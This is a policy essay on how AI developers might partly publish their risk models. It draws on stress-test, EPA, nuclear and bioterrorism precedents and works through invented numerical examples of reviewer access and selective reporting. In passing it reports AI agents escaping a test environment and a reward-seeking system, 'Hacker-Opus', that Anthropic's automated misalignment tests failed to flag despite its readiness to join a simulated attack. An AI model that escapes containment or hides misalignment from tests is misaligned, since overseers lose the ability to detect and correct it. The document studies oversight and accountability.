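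Two groups of specialists studied the same model and disagreed about whether its mathematics was wrong. Any competent mathematician could normally settle such a question, but the public could read the two sides' arguments and not the complete model. DHS's promise to improve later editions was equally hard to check, because the government restricted those too. The review may have changed how DHS worked, but the promise is weak evidence that it did. There is also no public evidence on whether the secrecy hindered any terrorist.

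### How AI differs

The most important difference is who writes the model. The Federal Reserve wrote the stress test and hid it from the banks, which had a reason to game it, whereas an AI developer writes its own risk model and hides parts of it from everyone else. Secrecy can't stop the developer from gaming its own model, and may make gaming easier, since the developer can choose a favorable assumption and then redact it. Chemical plants also assess themselves, but the EPA dictates the assumptions behind their worst-case scenario. Nobody dictates the assumptions in an AI risk model, even where the law requires the developer to assess catastrophic risk.

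Fear of gaming is therefore a poor reason for a developer to withhold its risk model from the public. Outside evaluators do have good reason to withhold their test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train its AI system to do well on them without making it any safer, much as a bank could move into type B loans.

The Federal Reserve's timing would help here. An evaluator could ask the developer to fix the version of the AI system, for example by publishing a hash of its weights, and release the questions only after testing that version. Other researchers could then criticize the questions. Writing new questions for the next system is expensive, but its developer could prepare for reused ones, just as banks could prepare for next year's scenario if they saw it in advance.

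AI also changes much faster. The board took eleven months to turn its proposal into final rules, longer than Anthropic plans to leave between risk reports. A developer that had to consult the public for a year before changing its risk model would be describing systems it had already replaced. The Federal Reserve's proposal offers a partial solution by requiring consultation only on material changes and defining "material" numerically. A change counts if it would move any bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or the average bank's by 0.1. The Federal Reserve can make smaller changes at once and explain them afterwards. Developers could adopt a similar rule, but they would first need numerical risk estimates.

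Barr's objection that the board could not take back its models is weaker for a training method or monitoring system that a developer will soon replace, but it applies fully to a new route to a biological weapon.

The third difference is how many past events each field can learn from. Banks record loan losses every quarter, and the Federal Reserve can fit its models to several recessions. EPA has data on thousands of chemical accidents. AI developers have had incidents, such as the agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment, but no catastrophe on the scale their risk models are supposed to cover. In this respect AI is much closer to bioterrorism. If outsiders cannot compare an estimate with what later happens, they can check it only by examining how the developer reached it, so a redaction hinders outside review more than it would in banking.

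Reading rooms would work poorly for the most dangerous parts of an AI risk model. They work for chemical plants because the main danger lies in the complete list, and a resident who reads about one plant learns little that would help a terrorist choose between thousands. A single new threat pathway, however, could be dangerous once one person has read it, because that person could remember it without a copy. Reading rooms would suit material that is hazardous only in bulk, such as hundreds of incident reports that together show which kinds of misbehaviour a developer's monitoring tends to miss.

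The bioterrorism review is the better precedent for the pathways themselves, provided that reviewers can work faster. The National Research Council published its final report about two years after DHS commissioned it. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about three months, though it addressed a narrower question. The dispute over the "alleged" errors also suggests appointing a second team with the same access before the first one reports, so that someone independent can settle disagreements about the mathematics.

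## How much accountability a partly published number keeps

Officials could use the 2006 bioterrorism assessment to rank biological agents but not to set a budget, because they never saw the total risk. If an AI developer publishes only the total, that figure may be enough to set a budget but not to judge whether it is credible.

How much this matters depends on how readers want to use the number. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, want AI companies to ask what they should publish, for whom, and which decisions it might inform. The table applies these questions to six ways of holding a developer to account.

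| Use | What the public needs | What an external reviewer can supply instead |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a developer to a threshold | The total | A judgment on the evidence and reasoning |
| Following a trend | Totals from a single method, and any change in the reasoning | Confirmation that nothing else changed |
| Comparing developers | Totals, and the inputs and reasoning that differ between companies | Totals recalculated on common assumptions |
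| Finding errors | Inputs, evidence and reasoning | One more expert reading |
| Scoring forecasts later | The total, and any inputs that events will soon test | A ruling on whether the event happened |
| Assigning blame | Evidence and reasoning, but only after the harm | A dated record of what the developer knew |

### What each use requires

Readers need the least supporting detail when a published risk estimate is bad news. In the invented example, a developer that publishes its total of 0.02 successes a year has admitted that it is over the limit of 0.015. Readers can demand action without seeing the inputs, since companies rarely exaggerate their own risks. If the developer had published 0.01, readers would want to know why the estimate was that low, and a reviewer who had seen the evidence could tell them whether to believe it.

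A developer can keep many inputs secret and still publish an informative trend, because an input that is wrong by the same factor every year doesn't change the ratio between two years' totals. But the trend can mislead if the developer changes its method between reports. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so a switch could make the total rise or fall when the risk had not changed. A developer that switches methods should publish that year's total under both.

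Errors do not cancel in this way when readers compare two companies, because one may have counted twenty hostile groups and the other forty. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says that scores make comparison easier but compress uncertainty, and that they are most misleading when used to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. Charnock and colleagues suggest a standard rating system for reviews whose scope and methods are similar enough. METR has proposed common questions for developers, such as whether their AI agents could get away with serious harm and how much automation is accelerating their research. These questions would help, but developers would still need to use the same assumptions when answering them.

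Companies would also have to agree on whether the total means the overall risk when their system is available or only the risk their system adds. Suppose five developers sell similar systems that together double the risk. Each could truthfully report that its system adds nothing, because attackers would switch to one of the other four. In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues warn of a related "marginal risk argument", in which a developer defends its governance by pointing to competitors whose governance is weaker. Comparisons are therefore a poor substitute for a fixed limit.

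Finding errors takes the most disclosure. METR found the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey by reading the questions, and could not have found them from a total alone. A reviewer can do this privately, but Cotra gives two reasons to want more readers. First, AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from publications, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally hard. Second, scientists outside the industry could be harmed if humans lose control of AI but gain much less than company employees from going faster, so they would probably balance safety and speed differently.

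Anyone can score a forecast without seeing its derivation, provided that its author fixed the event and the date in advance. But catastrophes are rare. If the true rate is 0.02 successes a year, the chance of ten years without one is 82%, and if it is 0.04, the chance is 67%. Ten years without a success therefore favour the lower rate by only 1.2 to 1, and it would take about 150 such years to favour it by 20 to 1.

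Some inputs can be tested much sooner. The developer in the example expects 2 attempts a year. If attempts arrive at random at that rate, the chance of ten or more in one year is below 1 in 10,000, so ten known attempts in a year would all but refute the forecast. Publishing that estimate would not help an attacker succeed. If publishing an input would help an attacker, the developer could commit to it with a hash and reveal it when it is time to score it.

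In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes another way to work around the lack of past disasters. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter thinks it should require the same for the most severe AI risks. The public could then compare the developer's number with one from firms that did not build the system, although the insurers' price would be only as reliable as the evidence they saw.

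Knowing whether a forecast was good does little to settle who is to blame. If an attack succeeds in a year for which the developer forecast 0.02, the forecast may still have been right. Investigators have to establish what the developer knew, what it assumed and who approved the decision, so they need the evidence and reasoning from the time. A reviewer's private report would help because the developer cannot rewrite it afterwards. Charnock and colleagues also propose making a named senior employee formally accountable for dealing with a reviewer's findings. They note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. These audits would leave another outside record.

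### How much a reviewer changes the odds

Suppose that readers initially see a 20% chance that an AI system is over its threshold. The developer reports "below" in 95% of cases when that is true and in 60% of cases when it is false. (These figures are invented too.)

Over the threshold, and reported "below": 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

Under the threshold, and reported "below": 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76

Chance that a system reported "below" is over: 0.12 / 0.88, or about 14%

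The report lowers the chance by only six percentage points, because this developer so often reports "below" whether or not that is true. A developer could make a false report in good faith if it relied on automated tests that failed to detect misalignment. Charnock and colleagues describe a reward-seeking system called "Hacker-Opus" in which Anthropic's automated tests detected no severe misalignment, although it was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face.

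A reviewer who exposes 70% of the false reports and never disputes a true one would provide most of the reassurance in an undisputed "below". The undisputed false reports would shrink from 0.12 to 0.036, and the chance that a system with an undisputed "below" is over its threshold would fall to 0.036 / 0.796, or about 4.5%.

Accountability disappears quickly if the developer can silence the reviewer or choose the evidence. The table assumes that the public sees no sign when a reviewer is silenced.

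| Reviewer's situation | Share of false reports exposed | Chance that an undisputed "below" is false |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0% | 14% |
| Sees everything and can publish | 70% | 4.5% |
| Sees everything, but the developer blocks half of the critical reviews | 35% | 9% |
| Can publish, but sees only evidence the developer selected | 20% | 11% |
| Selected evidence, and half of the critical reviews blocked | 10% | 12% |

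The last column shows what readers should believe if they know how good the reviewer's access was. Readers who don't know may do worse than they would with no reviewer. Someone who assumes full access will put the chance at 4.5% when the reviewer saw only selected evidence and the correct figure is 11%. With no reviewer, the same person would correctly have said 14%.

A developer can also choose which systems to have reviewed. Charnock and colleagues warn that when reviews happen only at the developer's discretion, it may be more willing to commission one if it expects a good result. If the developer in the example sends only 30% of its false reports to a reviewer who sees everything, the reviewer exposes 21% of them, only slightly more than with selected evidence. A fixed schedule removes that choice but gives the developer time to tidy up before the review. Nuclear safeguards inspectors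 and British food hygiene officers avoid this problem by visiting unannounced. Such visits would be harder to arrange in a company that must first vet its visitors and supply them with equipment.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block a review's findings but not hide its purpose and dates, so readers could draw conclusions from the missing findings. If the developer blocked every critical review and, for unrelated reasons, 10% of the others, a system whose review was blocked would have a 54% chance of being over its threshold.

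The assumption that the reviewer never disputes a true report is optimistic, but relaxing it changes little. If the reviewer wrongly disputed 5% of true reports, an undisputed "below" would still be false only 4.7% of the time. A disputed report would no longer prove that the system was over the threshold, but the chance would be 69%, which is high enough to justify delaying a release while someone checks.

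### What a bare number is good for

An author who gives a number commits to a claim that others can compare with later statements. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, METR objected that one indicator pointed to 1.97, which it could do because the private version contained figures. If both versions had said "substantially" instead, no one could have calculated such a figure.

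A total can also be informative when its components are too dangerous to print. In the example, the expected loss with AI help is $20 million a year. A defence programme that costs $5 million a year and halves the risk would reduce expected losses by $10 million a year. Legislators can decide to pay for the programme without knowing the three steps, though specialists would have to design it. An attacker who reads only "0.02" learns very little, because many combinations of steps would give the same total.

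Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study to put probabilities on reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and in 1979 the commission rejected some of its findings. But the study had also found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the risk than the dramatic ones regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island that year developed in much the same way, from seemingly minor failures. The commission later adopted numerical benchmarks, such as less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

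This is good evidence that a flawed estimate can be worth publishing, but weaker evidence for publishing a total alone. The useful discovery was in the breakdown by cause, and critics could make specific objections because they could read the assumptions.

### False precision, selection and not looking

An exact figure can make a risk seem better understood than it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that there are no relevant historical data for loss of control, so any probability for it rests mostly on judgment. A range represents the uncertainty better, but it can still mislead. For example, readers who assumed that METR's 95% interval for the acceleration at Anthropic covered every uncertainty would have ruled out 1.1 too soon. A published range therefore needs a note on which uncertainties it leaves out.

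A more serious objection is that a bare number can hide a biased choice of method. Suppose that a system is over its threshold and the developer has four reasonable ways to estimate the risk, each with a 30% chance of wrongly giving a total under the limit. If the developer picks one in advance, it has a 30% chance of a convenient error. If it tries all four and publishes the lowest total, the chance rises to 76%, assuming that the methods err independently:

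1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.76

The developer could describe the chosen method accurately and redact the other three as commercially sensitive. Banks in the Federal Reserve's stress test cannot do this, because they do not write the model. A developer could give up this option by naming its method before it has the results. If it does not, a reviewer should report the other methods' results, as METR did for its own estimate.

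Publication can also reward a developer for examining fewer threat pathways. Suppose one company examines a single pathway and reports 0.02, while another examines the same pathway and a second one, which adds 0.01, and reports 0.03. The second company looks more dangerous because it was more thorough. For incidents, Charnock and colleagues expect a similar pressure to leave a near miss out of a summary report because it caused no harm, even if it revealed an important weakness.

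Keeping the awkward findings confidential would deprive the public of the findings it most needs. A better response would be to penalize ignorance. A regulator could list the pathways that every developer must consider and assign a pessimistic default, say 0.02, to any that a developer has not examined. The first company's total would then be 0.04, which would give it a good reason to investigate. The regulator might have to share the list privately, since a public list would show attackers which pathways officials take seriously. The default would not cover pathways missing from the list, so a company could still gain by not looking for new ones.

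### Words with published boundaries

Some critics of numbers would prefer a verbal rating. This can work if the developer publishes numerical boundaries between the ratings before the assessment. Suppose "low" means fewer than 0.015 successes a year, "moderate" means 0.015 to 0.15, and "high" means more. The system in the example, at 0.02, is "moderate". Readers can tell from this rating that the system has crossed the limit of 0.015, because the developer set the boundary between "low" and "moderate" there.

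A verdict of this kind reveals less about redacted inputs than a total does. If the developer hides only the second probability, readers can calculate from the total of 0.02 that it is exactly 0.4, but from "moderate" they can tell only that it is at least 0.3. The developer also cannot widen or shift the range after seeing the answer.

A verdict in words hides large changes within a band. A sevenfold rise from 0.02 to 0.14 would leave the system "moderate", so words are poorly suited to tracking trends or scoring forecasts. They also exaggerate small differences at a boundary, and a developer that lands just below one should have to disclose that. For a poorly understood pathway, a broad band may still be the most that a developer can honestly offer, but it could publish a figure for the pathways with better data.

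Most companies have not got this far. Stelling and colleagues scored safety frameworks and offered credit for describing scenarios in words and attaching probabilities to them. They gave one developer 10% on that criterion because it had at least mentioned that it intended to quantify risks.

### Minimum conditions

A useful partial publication can be short. For the example, it might read:

> From January to December, with our safeguards running, we expect 0.02 successful attacks that use our system and cause over $1 billion in damage. The plausible range is 0.004 to 0.04. Our limit is 0.015 and applies to the central estimate, so we are over it. To prevent misuse, we have withheld two probabilities and the expert answers behind them. We have given these to the regulator, and they will stay confidential. We have also withheld our training records for commercial reasons and will publish them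 in two years. The reviewer states, "We chose what to read and saw everything listed above. The expert answers were material to our conclusion and raised our own estimate of the risk. The training records were not material."

Without a definition of the event, a developer could change the total by changing what it counts. Suppose that 0.02 had covered every successful attack and that a quarter of those attacks caused less than $1 billion in damage. Adding the words "over $1 billion" would cut the total to 0.015 without making anyone safer. The period and the phrase "with our safeguards running" matter for the same reason, since the risk could be far higher if somebody stole the system and removed the safeguards.

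Comparing the range with the limit requires a rule set in advance. Here the central estimate and the upper end are over the limit of 0.015 and the lower end is under it, so a developer free to choose the rule afterwards could defend either verdict. Using the upper end would be more cautious, but it would give the developer a reason to report a narrower range than its experts believe.

The log has to cover omissions as well as redactions, because a log of redactions alone would have missed the survey questions behind Anthropic's February report. A developer cannot list everything it left out, but it can list the evidence its conclusion depends on and any important evidence against it. Reviewers should meet the same standard. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark every place where non-public evidence informed its conclusions, so readers can see which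 judgments they could check for themselves.

In the statement on materiality, the reviewer should say whether the hidden evidence made them more or less worried. The word "material" alone leaves this unclear, and disclosing the direction would seldom help an attacker or a rival. The sentence about access is just as important, because readers need it to judge whether they are nearer the 4.5% or the 11% in the earlier table. Readers should also know whether the reviewer has a stake in the answer. Anthropic believes evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

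The release date should depend on the reason for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues suggest a short delay before publishing details of how an internal system relates to the company's public ones, with regulators and auditors seeing those details first. There may be no safe date to publish a route to a biological weapon, in which case the developer should say so and name who holds the full text. Anthropic told the British committee that it was still assessing the trade-off behind its redactions, but that statement does not commit it to anything.
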